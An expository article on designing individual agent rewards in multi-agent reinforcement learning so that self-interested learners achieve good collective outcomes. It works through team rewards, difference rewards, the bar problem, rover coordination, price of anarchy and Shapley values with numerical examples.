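# Designing individual agent rewards that lead to good collective outcomes

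## The problem of giving each agent a reward that serves the group

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers in a shared environment, where each one's choices affect the others' results. Examples include the routers that pass packets through a communication network and the drivers on a motorway. When the agents are programs that learn, each adjusts its behaviour to maximise a number called its *agent reward*. A separate function, the *global objective* G, scores how well the whole group does, for example by counting packets delivered per hour. Increasing the agent rewards does not necessarily increase G. Routers that each send packets along the quickest path, for instance, can jam the network for everyone. Reward design for groups is the study of how to choose agent rewards so that agents maximising only their own reward still produce a high G.

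Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked in general terms which agent rewards give a high G, assuming the learning algorithms work well enough for each agent to earn a high reward. They called this an inverse problem. Game theory and ecology mostly start from how individuals behave and work out what the group will do, whereas a designer starts from the desired group result and has to find individual rewards that lead to it.

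Training a single learner to control every agent would avoid the problem, but the number of joint actions quickly becomes too large. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million. Even with only two agents in small grid mazes, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, found that central control did much worse than agents that acted separately and learned to split the team's score between them. Many real systems also lack the communication that central control needs.

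### Learning agents and the game between them

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Its *policy* is the rule it learns for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. The program must occasionally try other actions to find out whether they would bring higher rewards, which is called exploration.

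The standard model for several learners is the *Markov game*, in which all agents act simultaneously at each step. Their joint action, z, and the current state of the world determine the next state and every agent's reward, usually with some randomness. The actions of everyone except agent i are written z_-i. The agents' rewards may agree or conflict. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) covers the case where all agents receive one joint reward. Even then, if each agent sees only its own part of the world, finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

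A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of behaviours in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Learners that settle tend to do so near an equilibrium, because anywhere else some agent could still gain by changing. The definition doesn't depend on G, so a group can be at equilibrium and still perform very badly.

It also matters who sets the rewards. In a *team*, one designer builds all the agents and sets every reward. Wolpert and Tumer described the agents' entire "psychology" as being at the designer's disposal, so the designer doesn't need auctions or the other devices economists use to get honest answers from people with private interests. In a *mixed-motive group*, the agents arrive with their own rewards, which partly agree and partly conflict. Wolpert and Tumer compare this to antitrust law, where a regulator can penalize monopolistic conduct but the firm's existing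 wish for profit remains. Delivery robots from rival companies sharing a pavement would also be a mixed-motive group, and a designer might control only some of them.

### Selfish reward

Take five agents, each of which can contribute to a common good or hold back. Contributing costs the contributor 1 and gives 0.4 to every agent, the contributor included. Each contribution therefore gains the group 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1, while the contributor ends up 0.6 worse off. Let G be the sum of the five payoffs, which in this game equals the number of contributors, and let each agent's reward be its own payoff, a *selfish reward*. One agent's situation then looks like this:

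| Others who contribute | Own reward if it contributes | Own reward if it holds back | G if it contributes | G if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5 | 4 |

In every row, holding back earns the agent 0.6 more and lowers the group's total by 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, nobody contributes and every agent gets 0, although each would get 1 if all five contributed. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated, is called a *social dilemma*. It arises here even though the five rewards add up to exactly G, so making the agents' shares sum to G does not prevent it.

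Wolpert and Tumer saw the same thing happen to learning agents. In their simulation, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights of the week to visit a bar. In one version, a night with x visitors had a value of x·e^(−x/6), which peaks at six visitors, and G was the sum of these values. Under an equal-split reward, each visitor received an equal share of the night's value, e^(−x/6).

G is highest when six agents attend on each of six nights and the other 132 all attend on the seventh, which is then worth almost nothing. From the formula, G for that week is about 13.2. But under the equal split, any of the 132 earns more by moving to a quieter night, and agents keep moving until there are 24 on every night. Nobody then gains by moving again, and G is about 3.1. In the actual runs, G under the equal split was very poor and got worse as the agents learned.

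### Team reward

The obvious fix is to give every agent G itself as its reward, which is called a *team reward*. In the five-agent game, each agent's reward is then the number of contributors. Contributing adds 1 to that number whatever the others do, so the dilemma is gone.

Agents given the team reward also reached the best arrangement in the bar problem, after 1,250 weeks when only one night counted towards G and after 6,500 weeks when all seven did. Wolpert and Tumer also tested a *difference reward*, which rewards an agent only for the change that its own action makes to G. With that reward, the agents reached the best arrangement five times faster in the one-night version and more than 30 times faster in the seven-night version.

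Suppose that in a group of 100, one agent's choice between two actions changes G by 1, and each agent's exploration makes G vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the agents explore independently, their variances add, so the other 99 together produce noise with a standard deviation of √99, or about 10. Averaging over n tries reduces this noise to about 10/√n, so the agent needs roughly 100 tries before the noise is as small as its own effect, and 400 before it is half that size. In a group of five, it would need 4 and 16 tries.

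Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the same sum for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in whatever direction seems to raise the reward. The variance of an agent's learning signal is roughly the variance from its own exploration plus N − 1 times the variance from each other agent, where N is the number of agents. A larger team must therefore average more estimates to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, as *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also concludes.

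Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns from a global reward alone needs a number of examples that grows about linearly with the number of agents. With access to local reward signals, a class of algorithms needs a number that grows only logarithmically. Team reward can still work in a particular system, since the linear bound describes the worst case. The 168 bar-goers succeeded with it, using a learning rule that Wolpert and Tumer themselves called extremely primitive.

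In other respects, the arithmetic above understates the difficulty. It assumes that the agents explore independently. If their exploration were correlated, the noise would grow in proportion to the size of the group rather than its square root. It also assumes that the other agents' behavior stays fixed while one agent does its averaging. In fact they are learning too, so the effect that the agent is trying to measure keeps changing. Learning can fail even with two agents. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier in which two independent learners with three actions each could not tell each other's exploration from randomness in the environment, and failed at a problem that looks trivial.

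Adding agents can make learning harder even when it makes the signal less noisy. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives an artificial example in which each of N agents has two actions. As N grows, the variance of the signal falls, but the chance that a learning step goes in the right direction falls exponentially. As an illustration, if G gives a reward only when every agent takes the right action, ten agents choosing at random between two actions would receive it about once in 1,024 tries and would have nothing to learn from in the rest.

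### Lazy agents

Team reward can also leave some members of the team doing nothing useful. Sunehag and colleagues named this the "lazy agent" problem and illustrated it with a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose, for illustration, that one player has come to score on three shots in ten and the other on one in ten. The team averages 0.1 goals when the weaker player shoots and 0.3 when it leaves the shot to its partner, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. It then never gets the practice that might have given the team two scorers.

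In experiments where a single learner controlled both agents, one agent became active and the other idle, because the second agent's exploration interfered with the first and lowered the team's reward. The same problem appeared in a task where two agents fetch objects along one narrow corridor, this time with agents that acted separately and had learned to split the team's score. Using the same network weights for both agents helped a good deal in that task, presumably because each agent then gains whatever the other learns.

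Other researchers use the word differently. In *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), laziness means that badly behaving agents collect positive rewards that their teammates earned. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) similarly describes agents that cannot determine their own contribution as complacent. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) trace lazy behaviour to agents that fail to work out whether they caused the reward. They estimated whether each agent's observations had a causal relation to the team reward. Penalising the agents for which they found none improved both the team's results and its members' individual skills.

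The two kinds of laziness probably need different remedies. When an agent collects reward it didn't earn, the natural remedy is *credit assignment*, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. But even a perfectly accurate measure of contribution would discourage the weak soccer player from shooting, because its shots lower the team's score at its present level of skill. It needs an incentive to keep trying until it improves.

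### Two requirements, and a tension between them

Selfish rewards and team rewards fail in opposite ways, and Wolpert and Tumer used these failures to identify the properties a good agent reward should have.

An agent's reward is *factored* if a change in that agent's behaviour alone raises the reward exactly when it raises G. Team reward is factored because it is G. The selfish reward in the five-agent game is the opposite of factored, because every change of action that raises it lowers G.

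*Learnability* is how strongly a reward depends on the agent's own behaviour compared with everyone else's. The team reward has low learnability in a large group. The selfish reward is more learnable because it includes only four-tenths of each contribution by others, while the team reward includes all of it.

In general, no reward can be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. In Wolpert and Tumer's example, two agents each choose a positive or negative number, and G is the product of the two. A perfectly learnable reward for one agent would depend only on its own number. But whether a larger number helps G depends on the sign of the other agent's number, so a reward that ignores the other agent will encourage the wrong change half the time. A designer can look for a reward that stays factored while removing as much of the noise from other agents as possible.

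Factoredness is also a weaker guarantee than it may sound. It concerns only changes by one agent while the others' behavior stays fixed, so it doesn't cover improvements that need two agents to change at once. Wolpert and Tumer point out that a change that raises both an agent's own reward and G may still lower other agents' rewards.

### What agents aim for and how fast they learn

Altering an agent's reward can change which behaviour is best for the agent, or it can change only how quickly the agent finds the best behaviour.

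In the five-agent game, adding a bonus of 0.7 to an agent's selfish reward when it contributes changes its best action, because contributing now gains it 0.1 instead of losing it 0.6. Subtracting the number of *other* agents who contribute from the team reward leaves the best action unchanged, because the agent has no influence over that number. The resulting reward is 1 if the agent contributes and 0 if it does not, without the noise from the other agents' choices.

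In tasks with many steps, an added reward can easily change the aim by accident. A soccer agent given a small bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over and never shoot. Sunehag and colleagues note that even with a single agent, only a small class of added rewards is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A designer who trusts G therefore has reason to make only changes that affect how fast the team learns.

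Such changes don't help in a mixed-motive group. If the selfish agents in the five-agent game learned ten times faster, they would stop contributing ten times sooner. Their goals have to change, and one way to do this is to add an *intrinsic reward* to the reward the environment gives, such as a penalty for getting more than the others. The designer can do this only for agents whose rewards they can change, and an agent with the added term may then get less reward from the environment than a neighbour without it.

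## Difference rewards pay each agent for the change it makes

An agent's difference reward is the value of G that the group achieved, minus the value G would have had if that agent had taken a fixed *default action* instead:

D_i = G(z) − G(z_-i, c_i)

Here z is the joint action, z_-i is what everyone except agent i did, and c_i is the default action, which is often "do nothing". In the five-agent game, if the default is holding back, D_i is the team reward minus the number of other contributors. This difference is the noise-free reward from the previous section.

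Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this reward the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have become without him. Game theorists call the same quantity marginal contribution (*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, 2026). In a simple case, the group collects items of fixed value, and each item counts once, however many agents collect it. D_i is then the total value of the items that only agent i collected.

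The proof that D_i is factored takes two lines. Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while everyone else's actions stay the same:

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = [G(z_-i, b) − G(z_-i, c_i)] − [G(z_-i, a) − G(z_-i, c_i)]
= G(z_-i, b) − G(z_-i, a)

The subtracted term cancels because it doesn't depend on agent i's action, so a change in that action changes D_i and G by the same amount. The same is true for any subtracted quantity that agent i cannot influence, as Tumer and Wolpert also state in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. The team reward is the special case in which that quantity is zero.

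### The bar problem worked through

In the seven-night version of the bar problem, a night with y visitors is worth y·e^(−y/6). The default action is to attend no night, so a visitor's difference reward is the value of the night they attend minus its value with one fewer visitor. The other six nights are worth the same with or without that visitor, so they cancel out.

| Visitors on the night | Value of the night | Equal split, per visitor | Difference reward, per visitor |
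|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.820 | 0.607 | 0.387 |
| 6 | 2.207 | 0.368 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 2.180 | 0.311 | −0.027 |
| 10 | 1.889 | 0.189 | −0.119 |
| 24 | 0.440 | 0.018 | −0.058 |
| 25 | 0.388 | 0.016 | −0.052 |

With ten visitors, the night is worth 1.889, and with nine it would be worth 2.008, so each visitor's presence lowers its value by 0.119. The equal split still gives each of them 0.189, so a visitor has no reason to leave unless some other night is less crowded. The difference reward gives each of them −0.119, so a visitor does better on any night where it would be at most the sixth to arrive, or on a night so crowded that one more person makes no difference.

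That last possibility explains how selfish learners can find the odd-looking best arrangement, with 132 agents crowded onto one night. The equal split leaves agents stuck at 24 per night. Under the difference reward, an agent that moves from there to become the 25th visitor on another night raises its reward from −0.058 to −0.052, and it raises G by the same 0.006. The next agent to join that night gains about twice as much. Agents keep moving to it until six are left on each of the other nights.

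At that point, every agent's difference reward is either 0.034 or almost exactly 0. The 168 rewards sum to about 1.2, far less than G, which is about 13.2. So difference rewards are a poor way to divide up a total, although they work well as incentives here.

### Why subtraction makes learning faster

Wolpert and colleagues defined learnability as a ratio of sensitivities. For a reward R,

learnability = |∂R/∂z_i| ÷ |∂R/∂z_-i|

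The numerator is how much the reward moves when agent i's behaviour changes slightly, and the denominator is how much it moves when everyone else's does. Switching from G to D_i leaves the numerator alone, by the proof above. The denominator becomes

|∂G(z)/∂z_-i − ∂G(z_-i, c_i)/∂z_-i|

In a large group, whether agent i takes part usually makes little difference to how the other agents' actions affect G. The two terms are then nearly equal, so the denominator shrinks and learnability rises.

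In the bar problem, suppose an agent leaves a night so crowded that its departure changes nothing, and joins a night with ten visitors. G falls by 0.130, so under the team reward, each of the 168 agents' rewards falls by 0.130, even on nights the agent neither left nor joined. Under the difference reward, rewards on those nights don't change, and each of the ten original visitors' rewards falls by 0.011, from −0.119 to −0.130. Wolpert and colleagues put the learnability of the difference reward in this problem at about 11 times that of the team reward.

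In their experiment, each agent kept an estimate of the reward it expected on each of the seven nights. After each week it moved the estimate for the night it had attended towards the reward it had received. It then picked the next night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates, and the randomness shrank over time. The learning settings were the same for all three rewards, and the learning curves are averages of 50 runs.

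In a typical example where all nights counted equally, agents on the difference reward had settled into the best arrangement by week 2,000, with an average G of 13.05. Agents on the team reward had reached 6.01 and were still moving toward the same optimum. Those on the equal split had spread themselves evenly across the week and had an average G of 3.25. Based on the convergence times in the previous section, agents on the difference reward needed fewer than about 220 weeks to converge in this version and about 250 when only one night counted.

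The speed-up is smaller than one might expect from the learnability ratio. Reducing noise elevenfold should cut the number of tries an agent must average by a factor of about 120, but the measured speed-ups were 5-fold and somewhat over 30-fold. Presumably some of the time is spent waiting for the randomness to shrink and for the other agents to settle, and a cleaner reward doesn't directly shorten either wait.

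Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in the one-night version and compared G at week 2,000. The equal split did badly at every size. The team reward did well in small groups and worse as the group grew, while results under the difference reward hardly changed with group size.

The bar problem is an easy test because agents affect one another only through attendance. Bin packing is harder because one misplaced item can make a bin overflow. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of 20 items an agent that chose its bin, within a search procedure that tended to keep better packings. The goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents on the difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, and those on the team reward used 7.8. Ordinary simulated annealing, which tries random changes and has no learning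 agents, used 6.0. Learning from the team reward was worse than not learning, although the annealing method had been tuned more.

### Choosing the default action

The proof of factoredness used no property of c_i, so D_i is factored whatever default the designer picks. Learnability, however, does depend on the default. Suppose the default in the bar problem were "attend on Monday". An agent that went on a Friday with ten visitors would then get −0.119 minus whatever its presence would have added on Monday. Its reward would be −0.506 if two others were there on Monday and −0.067 if 24 others were, so it would vary with Monday's attendance even though the agent went on Friday. The default "attend no night" avoids this, even though no agent in the experiment could choose it.

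The bin-packing study by Wolpert and colleagues also simulated 100 agents who each picked three of four music formats. G was the sum of everyone's happiness, which depended on their own tastes, their neighbours' choices and the price of each format. One version of the difference reward used an agent with no formats as the default, which made it essentially a Groves mechanism, an economists' scheme that ties each person's payoff to their effect on everyone else. Another version used an agent with all four formats and, by the study's account, outperformed the Groves-like version by over two orders of magnitude. This is probably because a default closer to real behaviour cancels more of the noise from other agents, and owning all four formats differs by only one format from any choice an agent could make, whereas owning none differs by three.

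One way to get a close comparison is to subtract an average over all the agent's possible actions, weighting each action a by a probability f(a):

AU_i = G(z) − Σ_a f(a)·G(z_-i, a)

Tumer and Wolpert call this the *aristocrat utility* because it measures how far above the average the agent's action was. They show that, under mild approximations, no other subtracted term gives higher learnability. They measure learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the gap in expected reward between two actions divided by the typical spread of the reward when the agent's action stays the same.

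The difficulty is choosing f. The natural choice is the agent's own current policy, but this makes the definition circular, because the reward then depends on the policy it is supposed to shape. Suppose an agent in the bar can be either the third visitor on a quiet night or the tenth on a busy one, with difference rewards of 0.387 and −0.119. If it picks each half the time, its average difference reward is 0.134, so its aristocrat utility is 0.253 for the quiet night and −0.253 for the busy one. Once it has learned to pick the quiet night nine times in ten, the average rises to 0.336, and its aristocrat utility for the quiet night falls to 0.051.

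The gap between the two actions is 0.506 in both cases, so the agent still prefers the right action at any given moment. But the agent's reward averaged over its own policy is always zero, however good the policy is, so a learner that compared whole policies by their average reward would rate them all equally. Treating f as fixed while the agent compares individual actions avoids this problem. In the bin-packing and music experiments, f was uniform over all actions. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), which a later section covers, use a similar average over the agent's policy.

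The extra effort can improve results in large groups. Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent an imperfect measuring device and let it choose whether to include the device's reading in a group average, so that the errors would cancel as far as possible. In a group of 100, agents on the aristocrat utility did best, and agents on the team reward had trouble learning anything. As the group grew to 1,000, results with the fixed-default difference reward improved only about as fast as results from choosing at random. Results with the aristocrat utility improved faster, and at 1,000 agents they beat a greedy search by a factor of up to 20. A fixed default worked at any group size in the bar problem, but that result does not hold for every problem.

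### Computing what would have happened

Nobody can observe the subtracted term directly, because it describes something that did not happen. But a designer with a formula for G and a record of what everyone did can evaluate the formula for what happened and for the alternative, and most of it often cancels in the subtraction. D_i can therefore be easier to provide than G. In the bar problem, an agent needs only the attendance on its own night, while the team reward requires someone to collect the attendance for all seven nights and send the result to everybody.

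A formula also lets agents explore without disturbing one another. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes CLEAN, a 2014 method by HolmesParker and colleagues in which every agent always takes the action it currently considers best. Each agent explores only by calculating what G would have been had it done something else.

When there is no formula for the team's score, the agents can try to learn one. In 2015 work that Moghaddasi also describes, Colby and colleagues had each agent learn its own estimate of the score and use it in place of the formula. Such estimates have to be very accurate, because D_i is usually a small difference between two large numbers. At the best arrangement in the bar problem, a 1% error in estimating G would be about 0.13, nearly four times the largest difference reward any agent receives there.

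A simulator is a third source for the outcome without the agent. Tumer and Agogino reran their air traffic simulator once for each agent, with that agent's contribution removed. This requires a simulator that can return to a given moment. If the simulated world is random, the runs must also use the same random draws. With independent draws, the noise in the two runs would add up, and the difference would have a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single run.

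Moghaddasi built a wildfire simulator that can replay any moment with the same random events. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads over a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. To compute an agent's reward at one step, the simulator repeats the step without the water that agent dropped or the line it cleared, and measures how much more burns. Moving earns no immediate reward, but the learning algorithm also credits each action with later rewards, so an agent can still learn to go to the fire.

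Moghaddasi then trained teams with one learning algorithm and changed only the reward. The burn score, which is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, was 26.6% under the team reward and 20.9% under the difference reward. The difference reward did better in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. It also did better in all eight against a *local* reward that counted the cells an agent had treated on or next to the fire, so individual feedback alone doesn't explain the gain. When Moghaddasi changed the rules so that ground crews had to carry water and could start firelines from burned ground, the advantage over the team reward grew to about ten percentage points.

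The replay covers only a single step. A crew that cuts a firebreak well ahead of the flames prevents no burning in that step, so it earns nothing for the work, even if the firebreak later stops the fire. A later section covers how to define D_i when actions have delayed effects.

### Tasks that no agent can do alone

If two wildfire crews treat the same cell in the same way, both earn zero because removing either one changes nothing. This is sensible if one crew finds something more useful to do, though in principle both could leave at once. A worse problem arises when a task needs more agents than are present.

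Researchers often study this with simulated rovers that explore a plane dotted with points of interest. In the basic version, a single rover within range can observe a point, and only the closest observation counts. Difference rewards work well there because they encourage the rovers to spread out. In the *tightly coupled* version, a point counts only if several rovers observe it at the same time. *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, 2019) explains why the difference reward then gives almost no signal. A rover that reaches a valuable point alone adds nothing to G, so it gets zero, the same as it would on empty ground. If a point needs three rovers and each of the other two happens to be nearby 5% of the time, a rover that finds the point will get a reward on about one visit in 400.

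Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, responded by adding imaginary partners. Where D_i compares the world with and without the agent, D++ compares the world as it is with a world containing n extra copies of the agent:

D++(i, n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] ÷ n

The program first calculates D_i, and also D++ with enough copies for the agent and its copies to meet the requirement by themselves. If D_i is at least as large, the agent receives D_i. Otherwise the program adds copies one at a time and pays the first D++ value that is higher than the one before. For a point worth 10 that needs three rovers, the reward of a rover at the point works out as follows:

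| Rovers at the point | G | D_i | D++ with 1 copy | D++ with 2 copies | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A rover that waits alone in the right place now gets a reward of 5, and more when a partner arrives, so it can learn to go there before any other rover has learned to. Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested teams of 12 robots with 10 points to observe, where each point needed three or six observers. They report that D++ outperformed both the team reward and the ordinary difference reward.

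D++ gives a signal in situations where D_i has none, but it is no longer factored, so it loses the exact match with G. Suppose two rovers are already waiting at the point worth 10, and another point, worth 40 and also needing three rovers, is empty. A third rover that joined the waiting pair would complete the observation and get 10. If it goes to the empty point instead, two imaginary copies bring it 40 ÷ 2 = 20, and the team gets nothing. The other two may follow, which would earn the team 40 instead of 10, but nothing in the reward guarantees that they will.

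Copies of an agent are also the wrong partners for it to imagine when a task needs different kinds of robot. Rahmattalabi and colleagues report good results for D++ in some mixed teams, but Dixit and colleagues found that agents using its standard way of choosing partners failed to coordinate in their mixed teams. They had each agent learn which type of partner to imagine. The agent counts how often imagining each type has produced a reward and adds a starting count for its prior belief. If there are three types, each starting at 1, and 6 of 10 imagined partners were drilling robots that produced a reward, the estimate for drilling robots is (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 3), or about 0.54. The agent accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates when it samples types, so it keeps trying less familiar ones. With 10 rovers and 18 points, this method did over 40% better than imagining partners of random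 types, and it kept its advantage with up to 15 types of rover.

### Several objectives at once

So far G has been a single number, but a team of rovers may have to survey two kinds of site with no agreed way to weigh one against the other. One option is to give each objective its own difference reward. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017) extended the factoredness proof to this case in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*. The subtracted term cancels separately for each objective, so an agent's actions keep the same ranking on every objective. The agent must still choose between actions that are good for different objectives, and the usual solution is a weighted sum, which commits the designer to a trade-off in advance.

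In *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2024) train a population of teams and keep a range of trade-offs, so they don't have to choose weights for the objectives. One team *dominates* another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. The teams that no other team dominates form a front. They measure the front's quality by its *hypervolume*, which is the volume of the region of possible scores that these teams cover, or the area if there are two objectives. An agent's credit is the front's hypervolume minus what the hypervolume would be if the agent's policy were replaced by a default, such as a rover staying where it started.

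Suppose one team scores 4 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and another scores 2 and 3. Measured from zero, they cover rectangles of area 4 and 6 that overlap by 2, so the hypervolume is 8. If replacing one member of the second team would cut that team's scores to 2 and 1, the first team would dominate it and the hypervolume would fall to 4, so that member's credit is 4. If replacing a different member would cut the scores only to 2 and 2, the hypervolume would fall to 6, so that member's credit is 2. This credit is factored with respect to hypervolume for the same reason that D_i is factored with respect to G: the default term does not depend on the policy under evaluation.

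An evolutionary algorithm then builds new teams from individual policies, favouring those with high credit, so a good policy can survive even if its original teammates were poor. *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards* (Thakar, 2026) reports improvements of up to 20% in rover tasks where rewards are rare. In one example, the most valuable sites needed every rover to observe them at the same time. The team trained with this credit found them and scored 19.5 and 16.5 on the two objectives, while a team trained without it scored 15.5 on both.

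Where an algorithm uses difference rewards matters a good deal. Yliniemi and Tumer (2015), in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations*, added them to NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm that Thakar and colleagues later built on. The rewards gave a median result better than the unmodified algorithm's best when used in the right place, but destroyed the system's performance when used in the wrong one.

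## How good the group outcome is when every agent maximises its reward

So far the main obstacle has been slow learning. Now suppose each agent always knows and takes the action that earns it the most, given what the others are doing. The rewards alone then determine which joint actions the group can settle on, and what matters is how high G is for those joint actions.

### Why improvement comes to a stop

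Whenever one agent alone changes its behaviour, its difference reward and G change by the same amount, so difference rewards create a *potential game* with G as its *potential*.

The best joint action is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain by changing its own action, that change would also raise G, which is already as high as it can be. Agents that improve their rewards one at a time also eventually reach a Nash equilibrium. Each improvement raises G, so the group never returns to an earlier joint action, and there are only finitely many joint actions, so the improvements must end. Selfish rewards don't always guarantee this. If one agent wants to be where the other is, and the other wants to be alone, they can keep moving forever.

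The team reward has the same equilibria as difference rewards, because the term that difference rewards subtract never changes an agent's best response, as *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) also notes. The points below about where perfect learners settle under difference rewards therefore apply equally to the team reward.

### A stable outcome can be a bad one

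Two agents each choose A or B, and G depends on both choices:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0 | 6 |

G is also 0 if either agent is absent. With absence as the default action, each agent's difference reward then equals G. If both choose B, each gets 6, and if only one switches to A, it gets 0. So they stay at B, although each would get 10 if both chose A.

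Chance can decide which outcome the agents reach. If one starts on A and the other on B, they end up both on A with a reward of 10 if the agent on B moves first, and both on B with a reward of 6 if the agent on A moves first. If both move at once, they swap places and still don't match, which is why the argument above requires them to move one at a time. Learners can also drift into the worse outcome. An agent that thinks its partner will choose A with probability q expects to earn 10q from A and 6(1 − q) from B, so B is the better choice whenever q is below 0.375.

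The *price of anarchy* is the value of G at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible G. (Studies of costs usually use the inverse ratio.) A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is optimal. In this game it is 0.6. If both agents choosing B were worth only 0.1, that outcome would still be an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy would be 0.01. Any useful guarantee therefore has to assume something about G, because for an arbitrary G, difference rewards guarantee almost nothing about the worst equilibrium.

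### When each extra agent adds less

*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden, 2018) studies problems in which agents choose among resources, such as sites to survey. A site of value v with k agents on it adds v·w(k) to G, where w(1) = 1. The designer knows w, but not how many sites there will be or which agents can reach them, so the price of anarchy is the worst ratio over all such problems.

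The guarantees in this part require that an extra agent never lowers G and adds no more than the agent before it did. A G that meets the second condition has diminishing returns and is called *submodular*. Surveying usually meets both conditions, because a second robot at a site adds less than the first but does no harm. In the bar problem, the seventh visitor lowers the value of the night, so the guarantees don't apply.

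Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium of the difference reward achieves at least half the best possible G. To see why, start from an equilibrium and add a copy of each agent at the site where that agent would be in the best arrangement. Extra agents never lower G, so it is now at least as high as in the best arrangement. With diminishing returns, each copy adds no more than the original agent would get by moving to that site, which at equilibrium is no more than its current difference reward. Diminishing returns also mean that these difference rewards add up to no more than G at the equilibrium. The copies therefore at most double G, so G at the equilibrium is at least half the best possible value.

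Agents can get stuck near that limit. In a *coverage problem*, a site counts once, however many agents survey it. Suppose agent 1 can reach site X, worth 10, or site Y, worth 9, and agent 2 can reach X or site Z, worth 1. The best total is 19, with agent 1 on Y and agent 2 on X. But if agent 1 is on X and agent 2 is on Z, agent 1's reward would drop from 10 to 9 if it moved, and agent 2's would drop from 1 to 0. So neither moves, and G stays at 11, which is 58% of the best.

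### Shares that add up to the total

Unlike difference rewards, the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always divides the total exactly. Imagine assembling the group one agent at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over all the orders:

φ_i = (1/N!) · Σ over orders [G(agents before i, and i) − G(agents before i)]

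In one example, one robot has a transmitter and two others have cameras. Each camera's pictures are worth 6 if the transmitter is there to send them, and nothing otherwise.

| Order of joining | Transmitter adds | Camera 1 adds | Camera 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter, camera 1, camera 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Transmitter, camera 2, camera 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Camera 1, transmitter, camera 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
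| Camera 2, transmitter, camera 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Camera 1, camera 2, transmitter | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera 2, camera 1, transmitter | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The Shapley values sum to 12, which is G. The difference rewards are 12 for the transmitter and 6 for each camera, which sum to 24. A later section covers using Shapley values to assign credit among language models.

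When the agents at a site are interchangeable, the Shapley value gives each of them an equal share of the site's value, as the equal split did in the bar problem. Under this rule, the two surveyors are no longer stuck. Agent 2 receives 5 by joining agent 1 on X, instead of 1 on Z. Agent 1's share then falls to 5, so it moves to Y, which brings the pair's total to 19.

But the equal split can also lead to a poor outcome. Suppose two agents can both reach X, worth 10, and Y, now worth 4.5. The best arrangement is one agent on each site, for a total of 14.5. Under the equal split, this isn't an equilibrium, because the agent on Y would get 5 by moving to X. Both agents end up on X, and G is 10. Under the difference reward, a second agent on X gets nothing, so it goes to Y.

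The equal split still makes a potential game, but the potential is no longer G. Paccagnan and Marden (2018) note in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* that any rule that rewards agents at a site according to how many are there makes a potential game. The potential is the sum, over all sites, of what a lone agent would get there, plus what each of two would get, and so on up to the number present. With one agent on each site, the potential is 10 + 4.5 = 14.5, and with both on X it is 10 + 5 = 15. When the second agent moves to X, the potential therefore rises from 14.5 to 15, while G falls from 14.5 to 10.

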